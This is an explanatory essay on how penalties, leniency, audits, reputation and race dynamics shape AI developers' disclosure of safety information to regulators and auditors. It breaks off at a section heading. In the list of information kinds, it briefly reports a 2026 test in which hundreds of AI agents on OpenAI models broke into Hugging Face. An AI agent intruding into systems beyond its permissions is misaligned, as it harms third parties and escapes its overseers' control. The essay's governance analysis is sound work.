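# Incentives for AI developers to disclose safety-relevant information to external overseers

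## What do developers know that overseers do not?

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic know things about their own systems that outsiders cannot easily find out, because they run the safety tests, keep the records of what went wrong, and often use new models internally before anyone else does. An overseer is a regulator, government evaluator or independent auditor whose job is to check a developer's safety from the outside. Disclosure means giving an overseer safety-relevant information, either in confidence or publicly. Developers have reasons both to disclose and to keep quiet, and penalties, subsidies and reputation affect how strong those reasons are.

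Brundage, Avin and colleagues had already observed in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that people outside an AI organisation are often badly placed to judge whether its conduct matches its stated principles. They urged developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people can check against evidence, but developers still hold most of that evidence.

### The information and the overseers

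Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, sorted what developers might report under three headings: development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. The kinds that matter most for safety are these:

- Plans for training, such as the computing power, data and objectives of a run that has not yet begun.
- Dangerous capabilities, such as evidence that a model can find an unknown flaw in common software and write a working attack on it.
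- Test results, including failures. In November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to models whose testing or release they had paused because the models fell short of safety standards, according to Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*.
- The state of safeguards, such as a procedure for screening customers that did not work or that the company never adopted.
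- Incidents. During a test in 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A Portuguese news report, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), puts the number of agents above 700.
- Near misses, such as a similar break-in that failed only because the target had changed a password the day before.

Overseers obtain this information in different ways. A regulator can demand it. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, gained its enforcement powers over those models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as legally binding, and each must warn the company that it risks a fine for incorrect,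 incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Office may evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can then appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

A government evaluator without the power to compel access has to ask for it. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits it and its American counterpart with finding, before release, problems that developers then fixed. But this testing can continue only while developers consent to it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company.

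Private auditors and evaluators receive only what their contract with the developer grants them, which is often little. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as any member of the public, and the few with more relied on the developer's goodwill. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (the evaluator puts questions to the model and reads its answers), grey-box access (the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings) and white-box access (the evaluator sees all of them and can retrain the model). Evaluators may also have little time. Two of them, including the UK institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The danger of limited access is a false negative, in which a model has a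 dangerous capability that nobody outside the developer detects.

### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists call this situation a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more and has different interests. Drug approval is a familiar case: a company runs a trial, and a regulator decides from the outcome how widely the company may sell the treatment. As *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) sets up the problem, the regulator does not know beforehand how well the treatment works, while the company may. (In writing on AI, "agent" often means the software, as it does in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). In the oversight of developers, the agent is the company.)

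Developers have two kinds of advantage over overseers, and each calls for a different remedy. The first is hidden information. For example, a developer may know from testing that its model gives a novice usable help with a dangerous pathogen, while the overseer does not. A rule or reward that makes reporting worthwhile can lead the developer to disclose the result. The second is hidden action, as when a developer expects an unwelcome answer and never runs the test. A penalty for concealing results doesn't apply in that case because no result exists. It may even make matters worse, since Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously. An overseer therefore has to ask what a developer tested as well as what it found.

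Developers themselves sometimes lack safety-relevant information. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told ECO and other journalists that AI companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. Rewarding developers for disclosure cannot produce information they don't have, though rewarding them for looking for it might.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that the interests of developers and overseers diverge because disclosure exposes the developer to legal liability, lost reputation and competition, while the benefits, such as accountability and better-founded trust, go mostly to others. Even a decent company can therefore disclose too little. They add that companies have a strong incentive to overstate legitimate grounds for secrecy, because they cannot credibly defend it as a way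 to keep cutting corners.

They write about software that makes decisions about people, in hiring or credit for example, so applying their argument to frontier AI developers is an inference. The part about costs and benefits carries over easily. Their claim that private firms are agents of the public is harder to apply, because it rests on those firms' legal duties, such as those under anti-discrimination law. The claim holds where the law gives an AI developer comparable duties, as the AI Act does. Elsewhere, "agent" is closer to an analogy, because the public depends on the developer but has never entrusted it with anything.

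The public deals with the developer indirectly. It relies on government, which may rely on an auditor, who relies on the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that private auditors do this work under public supervision, because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a similar chain, in which government licenses private regulators and companies must engage one of them. Each party in the chain is the agent of the one before it and has its own interests, auditors included. The chain continues inside the developer, where safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a release on schedule.

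Information can fail to reach overseers at any of these points, and some reaches them by another route. Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic but had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In early November 2026, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

### What counts as disclosure

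Developers should sometimes tell an overseer everything and the public almost nothing, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack, for example, is useful to attackers too. Kolt and colleagues would therefore share details of training only with governments, but would share information about risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well. Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and publish a redacted version. Confidential disclosure does less harm to the developer's reputation and sales than public disclosure, but the public has to trust the overseer to act on what it learns.

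How much a developer discloses is a poor guide to how candid it is. A disclosure can be selective, meaning that every statement in it is true but the choice of statements misleads, as when a developer reports only the test runs in which its safeguards held. It can also be empty, meaning that it gives the reader nothing to check. For example, some of the system cards that developers publish with new models mention outside evaluators without naming them or describing their methods. Reports can also be outright false, by mistake or by design. Any incentive that rewards reporting regardless of content will attract selective and empty reports along with candid ones.

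### A small game

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the strategies open to them, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for each player. For example, a developer that has found a serious fault in its model can disclose or conceal it, while the overseer can audit or take the developer at its word. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and the developer's payoff comes first in each cell.

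| | Overseer audits | Overseer trusts |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer discloses** | −4, −2 | −4, 0 |
| **Developer conceals** | −10, −2 | 0, −6 |

A developer that discloses a fault loses 4 through delay, repairs and lost sales. A developer that conceals it loses 10 in fines and lost trust if the overseer audits, and nothing otherwise. The overseer loses 2 by running an audit, which for simplicity always finds the fault. It loses 6 if the fault stays hidden, because it is responsible for the public's safety.

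An equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. None of the four cells is an equilibrium. If the overseer trusts, the developer does better to conceal; if the developer conceals, the overseer does better to audit; if the overseer audits, the developer does better to disclose; and if the developer discloses, the overseer does better to trust. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both players choose at random with fixed probabilities. The overseer audits 40% of the time, so concealment costs the developer 4 on average (0.4 × 10), the same as disclosure. The developer conceals one time in three, so trusting costs the overseer 2 on average, the same as an audit. The developer therefore sometimes conceals even though both players reason faultlessly.

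### From reasoning to copying

Evolutionary game theory drops the faultless reasoning. It describes a population of actors who each follow some strategy and tend to copy those who are doing better. The standard formula is the replicator equation:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f})$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of the population that follows strategy $i$, $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate at which that share changes, $f_i$ is the strategy's payoff, and $\bar{f}$ is the average payoff across the population. A strategy's share grows in proportion to its current size and to how far its payoff exceeds the average. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), for example, starts with equal shares of three types of AI player and uses the equation to find which type spreads.

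With the invented numbers, if 20% of developers disclose and overseers audit half the time, disclosers get −4 and concealers get −5 on average. The population average is 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × (−5) = −4.8, so the share of disclosers changes at a rate of 0.2 × (−4 + 4.8) = 0.16. After a tenth of a unit of time, it has risen from 20% to about 21.6%. If overseers audit only 30% of the time, concealers get −3, the average becomes −3.2, and the share of disclosers shrinks at the same speed. The dividing line is again an audit rate of 40%. If overseers also adjust their auditing, the disclosure and audit rates may cycle instead of settling.

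A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, a few actors who try something else cannot displace it. Let $E(S,T)$ be the payoff of strategy $S$ in a population that plays $T$. Then $S$ is stable if, for every alternative $T$, either $E(S,S) > E(T,S)$, or the two are equal and $E(S,T) > E(T,T)$. With audits fixed at one half, disclosure is stable because a lone concealer would get −5 while the others get −4. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes a stable strategy as one particular fixed point of the replicator dynamics. A population in which everyone conceals is also a fixed point, even when disclosure would pay better, because there is no discloser to copy.

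*To regulate or not* (2019) sets out the best-known evolutionary model of AI companies, the AI race model (DSAIR), in which teams compete over many rounds and in each round choose either to be safe or to be unsafe for the sake of speed. Bova and colleagues add private regulators who may or may not invest in good detection. Nobody in either model discloses or conceals anything, so applying the results to disclosure is an inference. That inference is sound only to the extent that concealing information resembles cutting corners, with a gain now and a risk of punishment later. The two don't always go together, since a company can be careful but secretive, or reckless and quite open about it.

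Modellers assume that actors imitate one another, rather than have perfect foresight, because there is so much the actors cannot calculate. Bova and colleagues argue that companies do not know what a new technology will be worth and regulators do not know how hard it will be to evaluate, so both will experiment and copy whoever does well. In their simulations, a player is at least 90% likely to adopt a strategy whose payoff is one standard deviation higher than that of its current strategy.

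The replicator equation describes a population so large that chance cancels out, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. If there are five developers and one changes its mind, the share that disclose moves by 20 percentage points. Models of finite populations allow for chance, but Bova and colleagues use 50 companies and 50 regulators. By their formula, a new strategy that starts with one company and does no better than the old one spreads to the whole population with probability 1/N, which is 2% among 50 companies and 20% among five. They concede that large companies may look further ahead than small ones and copy less. They defend the method as a useful first approximation and argue that even a few companies are active in many applications of AI. This defence is partly convincing for disclosure, because a developer decides whether to disclose with every model and every incident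 and can learn from its own past.

Concealment is also harder to study with population models than cutting corners is, because developers can copy a successful strategy only if they see it succeed, and successful concealment is hidden from rivals as well as overseers. Rivals do see the developers that were caught concealing and those that lost out by disclosing. Population models can still indicate whether a given penalty or payment makes disclosure more or less likely, but their percentages are not forecasts of what five particular companies will do.

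## When does a developer disclose without being made to?

A developer with good safety results has a reason to publish them even where no law requires it, because customers and investors may think better of the developer. Once some developers have published, people start to wonder whether the others have bad results. Economists worked out in the early 1980s how much disclosure this suspicion can produce by itself.

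### Silence as bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) model sellers who know their product's quality and buyers who do not. The sellers may stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can verify whatever they state. In what is known as the unravelling argument, both economists conclude that buyers will assume the worst of a silent seller, and that sellers will therefore reveal what they know.

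Suppose that every AI developer has a safety score, that the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that each developer knows its own. (The numbers here and in the variants below are invented.) Customers and investors cannot see the scores of silent developers, so they value each one at the average for the silent group. If everyone is silent, that average is 50. A developer with a score of 80 gains 30 points by publishing, and every other developer above 50 also gains. Once they have all published, the silent group runs from 0 to 50 and its average drops to 25. A developer with a score of 40 was better off silent at first, but now gains by publishing. The average drops to 12.5, then to about 6, and so on until only a developer that scores 0 has no reason to publish.

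Grossman and Milgrom model sellers who choose whether to disclose or conceal information, so applying their argument to AI developers is an inference. The argument holds only if publishing costs nothing and the audience can check what a developer publishes, knows that the developer has results, and treats silence as bad news.

Frontier AI often fails to meet the first condition, because outsiders can seldom check a developer's safety claims. If any developer can claim a safety score of 80, a published 80 is weak evidence of safety, and a developer that publishes nothing looks no worse than the rest. Safety is also measured by many tests, so a developer can choose which results to disclose, and even a suspicious reader will notice what is missing only if they know which tests to expect.

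### What a cost or an excuse does

Now suppose that publishing costs 15 points whatever the score. The cost might be legal exposure, or technical detail that helps competitors. If developers below some threshold $t$ stay silent, the audience values them at $t/2$. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

$$t - 15 = \frac{t}{2}, \qquad \text{so } t = 30$$

Developers that score below 30 stay silent, and the audience values them all at 15. A developer with a score of 29 would get only 14 by publishing, after subtracting the cost of 15, so it keeps quiet. The threshold is always twice the cost, so a cost of 50 would silence everyone. A moderate cost therefore hides the least safe developers, the ones an overseer most needs to hear from.

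Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), considered an audience that cannot tell whether a silent company has anything to disclose. Let publishing be free again, but suppose that half of all developers have no test results. Out of 100 developers, 50 are silent because they have nothing to publish, and their average score, if anyone measured it, would be 50. Of the 50 with results, those below a threshold $t$ hide among them. There are $t/2$ of these, with an average score of $t/2$. At the threshold, publishing and hiding are worth the same:

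$$t = \frac{50 \times 50 + \frac{t}{2} \times \frac{t}{2}}{50 + \frac{t}{2}}, \qquad \text{so } t \approx 41$$

About 21 developers with poor results stay silent, and the audience can't distinguish them from the 50 that have no results, so it values all 71 at about 41. The developers hiding poor results gain about 20 points, since their true average is about 21. The developers with no results lose 9 points because the audience can't rule out that they are hiding poor ones.

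Even when few developers lack results, developers with poor results can withhold them. If $q$ is the share of developers without results, the threshold below which the others can withhold theirs is $100\sqrt{q}/(1+\sqrt{q})$. This is about 24 when one developer in ten lacks results, and about 9 when one in a hundred does.

### Deliberate ignorance

In Dye's setting, a developer does better by testing, even though having no results is a good excuse for silence, if the test is free and nobody else learns that the developer ran it. A developer that tests can withhold any score below 41 and still get 41, or publish a higher score, which will average about 71. Testing is therefore worth about 59 in expectation, compared with 41 for not testing.

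Not testing becomes attractive when a developer already suspects that its model would score badly. If it expects a score below 41, it is unlikely to get a result worth publishing. The test would cost money and leave a record that an employee could leak or a court could demand. A bad result may also oblige the developer to delay a release it could otherwise have made in good conscience.

A duty to publish every result can also discourage testing by developers with no such suspicion. Testing was profitable because developers could bury bad results, which the duty prevents. The audience can now infer that a silent developer hasn't tested, and values it at 50. Testing also yields 50 on average, so even a small cost makes it unprofitable. This is one way to arrive at Kolt and colleagues' warning about such duties.

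An overseer can respond by requiring the tests as well as the results, or by making it public which developers ran them. If everyone knows that a cheap, standard test exists, developers that expect to do well will run it, and suspicion will fall on the rest, just as it does on developers that don't publish their results. This works less well where experts disagree about what a proper test is, because a developer can run a weak test and truthfully report that it found nothing.

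### When nobody minds the silence

Unravelling also stops if the audience does not read silence as bad news. Suppose the audience keeps valuing every silent developer at 50, no matter who has already published. Developers above 50 then publish, and the rest stay silent. If half the audience is trusting in this way and the other half is suspicious, only developers below 33 stay silent.

Trusting audiences are plausible in AI because a customer will be suspicious of a missing result only if they know that the developer ran the test or should have. Where few developers report a given kind of result, its absence looks normal. Customers may also care more about how well a model works than about how safe it is, in which case publishing or withholding a safety score has little effect on sales. Capability results help to sell the model, so developers may well publish those in detail and say little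 about risks.

### What rivals learn

When a developer discloses how capable its systems are, its competitors also learn whether they are ahead or behind, and may take more or fewer risks as a result. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that skimp on safety to be the first to build a powerful AI, and reaches the surprising result that information about capabilities increases the danger. True information that does harm when it spreads is called an information hazard.

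Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this result depends on how reliably the stronger competitor wins. In their model, two states race to build a dangerous technology, and each chooses how much to invest in safety. The states don't choose whether to disclose; the modellers set what each knows about the other's capability and compare the outcomes. The model therefore bears on whether disclosure makes a race safer, but not on whether anyone would want to disclose. Applying it to companies is an inference, though Emery-Xu and colleagues make it themselves in a summary that discusses AI labs.

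Each state $i$ starts with a capability $x_i$, drawn evenly from between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is $k_i = x_i - s_i$. Its chance of beating its rival $j$ is:

$$\Pr(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}}$$

The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability $s_i$ and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. Each state gets 0 in a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is enmity, or how much a state minds losing.

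The parameter $m$ is decisiveness, meaning how much a lead in performance determines who wins the race. If one of two evenly matched states cuts its safety by 0.2, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when $m$ is 1, to 77% when $m$ is 6, and to 98% when $m$ is 20. In each case, the cut also adds 20 percentage points to the chance that the state's own victory ends in disaster. The gain is not worth that risk when decisiveness is low, but cutting safety becomes tempting when decisiveness is high.

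When states know each other's capabilities, the effect on safety depends on the gap between them. If the gap is large, they compete less, because the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader has little fear of being overtaken. States that learn they are close neglect safety to get ahead. When capabilities are private, a weak state doesn't know how strong its rival is, so it takes risks with safety in case the rival is weak too.

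In a highly decisive race, close rivals can be the main danger. As $m$ grows without limit, a leader ahead by a gap $\Delta$ chooses a safety level of $\Delta/\eta$, capped at 1. With enmity $\eta$ at 0.9, a leader ahead by only 0.09 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. If capabilities range from 0 to 3, the limiting formulas give an overall disaster risk of 27% when capabilities are public and 13% when they are private.

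When luck matters more, close rivals quickly become careful again, since a small lead no longer improves their chance of winning by much. States that don't know their position relative to rivals adjust more slowly. In an example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with $\mu$ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private information is more dangerous until $m$ reaches 6, and public information is more dangerous above that. At the switching point, a state that leads by a tenth of the whole capability range wins about 70% of the time. They also show that a race in which states don't know their own capability is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own. This result has little practical use, since developers can hardly avoid learning roughly how good their models are.

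They illustrate the model with four historical cases:

| | Rivals close together | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities private** | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| **Capabilities public** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile race is the best argument for openness. Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they did not have, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built as fast as it could. By 1961, when it learned of its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The space race is an argument against openness, because the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that a close rival had reached orbit first, and they sped up a programme they had not treated as urgent. The four cases make the mechanism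 easier to believe, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and each has other explanations.

For AI, then, much depends on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that leading labs regularly published capability results while still investing in safety, which would be odd in a perfectly decisive race. They conclude that openness about capabilities seems beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. But this may not last, because they expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one and when competitors are confident of rapid progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the Americans were spending heavily and working in secret. To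 the extent that AI developers now advance by scaling up methods they already understand, publishing exactly how close they are to one another is riskier than it was a few years ago.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also gives some reason to doubt that a developer will race less hard once it knows it is behind. It reports that falling behind led players to make more unsafe choices. However, the finding came from exploratory analysis, and unsafe play in the experiment put only the player at risk, whereas in a real race it could harm everyone.

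What a developer reveals also matters. In the race model, states learn how far ahead a rival is but cannot copy what it knows. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. Labs then slow down to the pace they would have chosen together, because none can get ahead and each bears all the hazard that its own research adds. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch it to 69. However, the result requires every lab to publish, and a lab with a valuable lead would want to avoid publishing immediately.

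In practice, developers tend to disclose late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) accounts for this with a race model in which a firm's internal capabilities become visible, and start to produce profit and risk, only after a deployment lag. The lag is realistic for visibility but less realistic for risk, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

Faster information does not always help either. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, summarised a model of two firms that must each decide when to stop racing. In the model, when the firms trust each other moderately, quick detection of a rival's stopping gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first, which can mean that neither does. Stopping becomes self-enforcing only when detection is very fast, and when trust is low, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium.

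### Warnings that look like manoeuvres

So far, developers have wanted to hide bad news about their own systems. A developer may also find evidence that AI in general, including the systems its rivals are building, is about to become dangerous. It might want to share that news, and even exaggerate it.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two competing AI labs that each have a private early warning system, meaning some way of detecting that a catastrophic risk is near. Each lab chooses whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its warning evidence to the other lab. Unlike the race models above, this one includes a choice about disclosure, although the disclosure is to a rival, not an overseer.

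When a lab warns of a risk, its rivals have good reason to be suspicious. A rival that believes the warning may spend money and time on safety while the lab that issued it pulls ahead. A lab could therefore gain by exaggerating a risk, and an honest lab has no simple way to show that it isn't doing so. As a result, rivals may ignore even a true warning.

A made-up example, not from the paper, shows how much suspicion can weaken a warning. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a serious risk is near. The other lab's system gives a warning in 80% of cases when the risk is real and in 10% of cases when it is not. If the rival trusts the lab completely, a warning raises its estimate from 10% to 47%. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the lab would have announced a warning regardless, its estimate rises only to 15%. A rival that acts only when its estimate reaches 30% would therefore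 act on the warning if it trusted the lab, but not if it had this suspicion, even though the evidence behind the warning is the same.

Selective disclosure makes this worse. According to the paper, a lab that selects evidence to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence. Even a lab that sincerely believes in the danger may be tempted to do this, because it wants its rival to act. But a rival that knows about the temptation will discount everything it receives, including the parts that need no exaggeration.

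The paper's remedy requires rivals to be close to verifying the evidence themselves. In the invented example, if the rival could expose nine out of ten false warnings, a warning that survived its checks would raise the rival's estimate to 38%, enough for it to act. But the lab that most needs to hear a warning may not yet have built a system that can show the danger, and giving it the means to check could help it catch up.

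Belief alone may not be enough. The paper also identifies what it calls a hysteresis trap, in which labs set the level of risk at which they would act too high, for fear of losing their place in the race. Even compelling warnings then fail to set off coordinated action. Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its present state after conditions have changed enough to justify another. For instance, suppose that each lab would run the safety project at an estimated risk of 30% if its rival did the same, but only at 80% if it had to go alone. When the estimate reaches 60%, both would prefer a world in which both act, and neither starts. Had they already been acting together, they would have carried on at 60%, and at 40% as well. (These thresholds are invented too, and are one simple way in which such a trap can arise.)

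*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about warning shots, which are disasters serious enough to frighten people but small enough to survive. In its winner-takes-all race, a warning shot may convince the players that the danger is greater than they thought, but it barely changes the pressure to deploy first. A player that rates its own chances above its rival's may even speed up. The warning helps only if someone responds by changing the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause. In both papers, the main obstacle is what a developer stands to lose by acting, which better evidence does not reduce.

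The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to models they had paused while pressing for stricter rules that would bind their competitors. A competitor could take this for candour or for strategy. The early-warning model suggests that the pauses make the leaders' statements more credible, because a company that only wanted to slow others down would have preferred to continue its own work. An outsider would still have to check that the pauses were real and set the companies back.

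### Telling an overseer in confidence

Most of these results concern disclosure to the public or to rivals. Developers can also tell an overseer in confidence, but none of these models includes an overseer who keeps secrets, so what follows about confidential disclosure is inference.

Unravelling also applies to disclosure to an overseer if the developer benefits from the overseer's good opinion. Customers cannot reward results they never see, so the overseer has to provide the reward, perhaps through quicker approval or fewer inspections. If it does, confidentiality should help, because the developer gives away less. If confidentiality reduces what a developer loses by disclosing from 15 points to 5, only developers below 10 stay silent, compared with those below 30 before. An overseer is also more likely than the public to be suspicious of silence, since noticing missing information is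 part of its job. If the overseer's good opinion brings no benefit, a developer with good results has no reason to disclose them, and the overseer has to rely on penalties or payments.

An overseer that cannot tell whether a developer ran a test is in the same position as Dye's investors, even if it promises to keep the results secret. But it is better able than the public to find out, because it can ask for a list of the tests the developer ran and question the people who ran them.

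Disclosing results only to an overseer mostly removes the information hazard, as long as the results stay secret, because rivals who don't know the race is close cannot react to it. But secrecy also removes the benefit of openness, since developers that wrongly believe they are behind will keep taking risks to catch up, as the Americans did in the 1950s. An overseer that saw everyone's results could correct this mistake without publishing the details, although telling one developer that it is comfortably ahead also reveals something about the others.

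*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws lessons from games in which people played out the development of advanced AI. It suggests that mandatory transparency could play a critical role even if only government officials receive the information. It also reports that theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in the games. An overseer that collects sensitive material from every developer becomes an attractive target for theft, and developers will weigh that risk before they volunteer anything.

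A confidential overseer may be most useful when developers report warnings, because it can compare what several of them report without showing any of them the others' evidence. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an alarm based on such comparisons. It would go off when, for example, the same type of attack gets past the safeguards of two or more labs within one reporting period, or when several labs cross a dangerous-capability threshold they had declared beforehand. A lab can exaggerate its own warning but cannot easily get a competitor to report the same thing. Agreement is weaker evidence if the labs use the same flawed test or all favour the same regulation.

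An overseer also has less to lose than a rival by believing a warning, because it isn't competing. Developers can still try to use the overseer to their advantage by understating faults in their own systems and exaggerating dangers that would justify restricting someone else's. When only one developer has a system advanced enough to show the danger, no other developer can corroborate the warning, so the overseer has to examine the evidence itself.

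## How do audits, fines and leniency change the decision?

A developer with bad news may gain nothing from an overseer's good opinion. The overseer can still try to make concealment worse for the developer than disclosure by auditing more closely, punishing concealment more heavily, or being more lenient with developers that come forward.

### The disclosure condition

Suppose that a developer has found a serious fault in its model. If it discloses the fault to an overseer, it loses $D$ through delay, repairs and lost sales, and may receive a payment $G$ for coming forward. If it conceals the fault, there is a probability $p$ that the fault comes to light anyway. The developer then loses $D$ after all, pays a fine $F$, and suffers a loss of trust worth $R$. If the fault never comes to light, concealment costs nothing. Disclosure therefore pays when:

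$$D - G \le p\,(D + F + R), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p \ge \frac{D - G}{D + F + R}$$

The 40% audit rate in the earlier game was an instance of this condition, with $D$ at 4 and $D + F + R$ at 10. Now let $D$ be 100, with no payment and no loss of trust. (These amounts and the later ones are invented, except where a law sets them.) If the fine is 1, $p$ must be at least 100/101, so the developer discloses only if it is at least 99% sure that the fault would come out. If the fine is 300, a probability of 25% is enough.

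Fines have diminishing returns. Raising the fine from 300 to 600 lowers the required probability only from 25% to 14%. A loss of trust has the same effect as a fine of the same size, because a developer that is caught bears both. With a fine of 300, paying the developer 50 to disclose would halve the required probability from 25% to 12.5%.

A developer's decision to disclose a fault depends on its own estimate of the chance of detection, which may differ a lot from the overseer's audit rate. If an overseer audits half of all models and its audits find half of the faults, audits alone give a 25% chance of detection. The developer also has to consider that leaks, accidents or outside researchers could reveal the fault.

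The condition assumes that late discovery costs a developer as much as immediate disclosure would have. It may cost less, because a model may have earned most of its revenue before anyone finds the fault. If discovery costs the developer only 20 in repairs and lost sales, instead of 100, the probability of detection needed to make disclosure worthwhile under a fine of 300 rises from 25% to 31%. Under a fine of 1, concealment would be cheaper even if detection were certain, since the developer would lose 21 later instead of 100 now.

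*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses a similar trade-off among people who can lie to obtain a benefit, such as welfare applicants who understate their savings. The expected gain from a lie is the payment minus the penalty multiplied by the chance of an audit. The model covers false reports but not silence, and it does not concern AI developers. The paper shows that higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help the authority, even if applicants settle on the pattern of lying that hurts it most. It also implies that, for a given penalty, the authority must audit the most rewarding claims most often. The equivalent for AI would be to check most often the claims that benefit a developer most, such as a report that a powerful new model has no dangerous capabilities.

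### How lenient should an overseer be?

So far, a developer that discloses pays no fine. But the fault itself may be an offence, for example because the developer skipped a test that the law required. If a developer that reports itself pays a reduced fine $r$, disclosure costs $D + r$, and the condition becomes:

$$p \ge \frac{D + r - G}{D + F + R}$$

With $D$ at 100, a full fine of 300, and no payment or loss of trust, the required probability depends on leniency as follows:

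| Fine for a developer that reports itself | Detection probability needed for disclosure to pay |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 200 | 75% |
| 300 | 100% |

Without leniency, then, a developer has no reason to report unless it is certain that the fault will come out.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) works out how much to reduce the fine for offenders who report themselves. In its model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act, and those who commit it decide whether to report it. An authority examines a share $p$ of those who have not reported, always discovers the truth, and fines offenders $s$. People who report themselves pay $r$ and are not examined. Reporting has no other cost in the basic model, so offenders report whenever $r \le ps$. For example, if the full fine is 300 and the authority examines 40% of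 those who have not reported, offenders will report for any reduced fine up to 120.

Setting the reduced fine at exactly $ps$ leaves the deterrent unchanged, because a company that breaks the rule expects to lose 120 either way. But the authority saves money because it has fewer companies to examine. If 200 of 1,000 companies have broken the rule and all of them report it, the authority examines 40% of the remaining 800, which is 320 companies instead of 400. Offenders who dislike risk also benefit, since they pay a certain 120 instead of either 0 or 300. The same reasoning applies to accidents, such as a chemical spill that a company reports when it happens.

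Kaplow and Shavell do not model AI developers, and a developer that reports a fault also loses $D$, so extending their result takes a further step. For a fault to cost the same whether the developer reports or conceals it, the reduced fine has to be:

$$r = pF - (1-p)D$$

With $D$ at 100 and $F$ at 300, the reduced fine is 100 when the detection probability is 50%, 60 when it is 40%, and zero when it is 25%. Below 25%, forgiving the whole fine is not enough, and the overseer would have to pay developers to report.

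Leniency beyond this level encourages disclosure but weakens the incentive to avoid faults. When the detection probability is 50%, a fault costs the developer 200 on average if it conceals the fault, and also 200 if it reports the fault and pays a fine of 100. If the overseer waives the fine completely, the fault costs only 100, so the developer has half as much reason to prevent it. An overseer might accept this for faults that developers can hardly avoid, where hearing about the fault matters more than deterring it, but generous leniency makes less sense for faults caused by carelessness.

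Leniency also does not replace audits. Offenders report because they fear being audited, so the authority has to keep auditing those who stay silent, even when nearly every offender reports and most audits find nothing.

### What happened when regulators offered leniency

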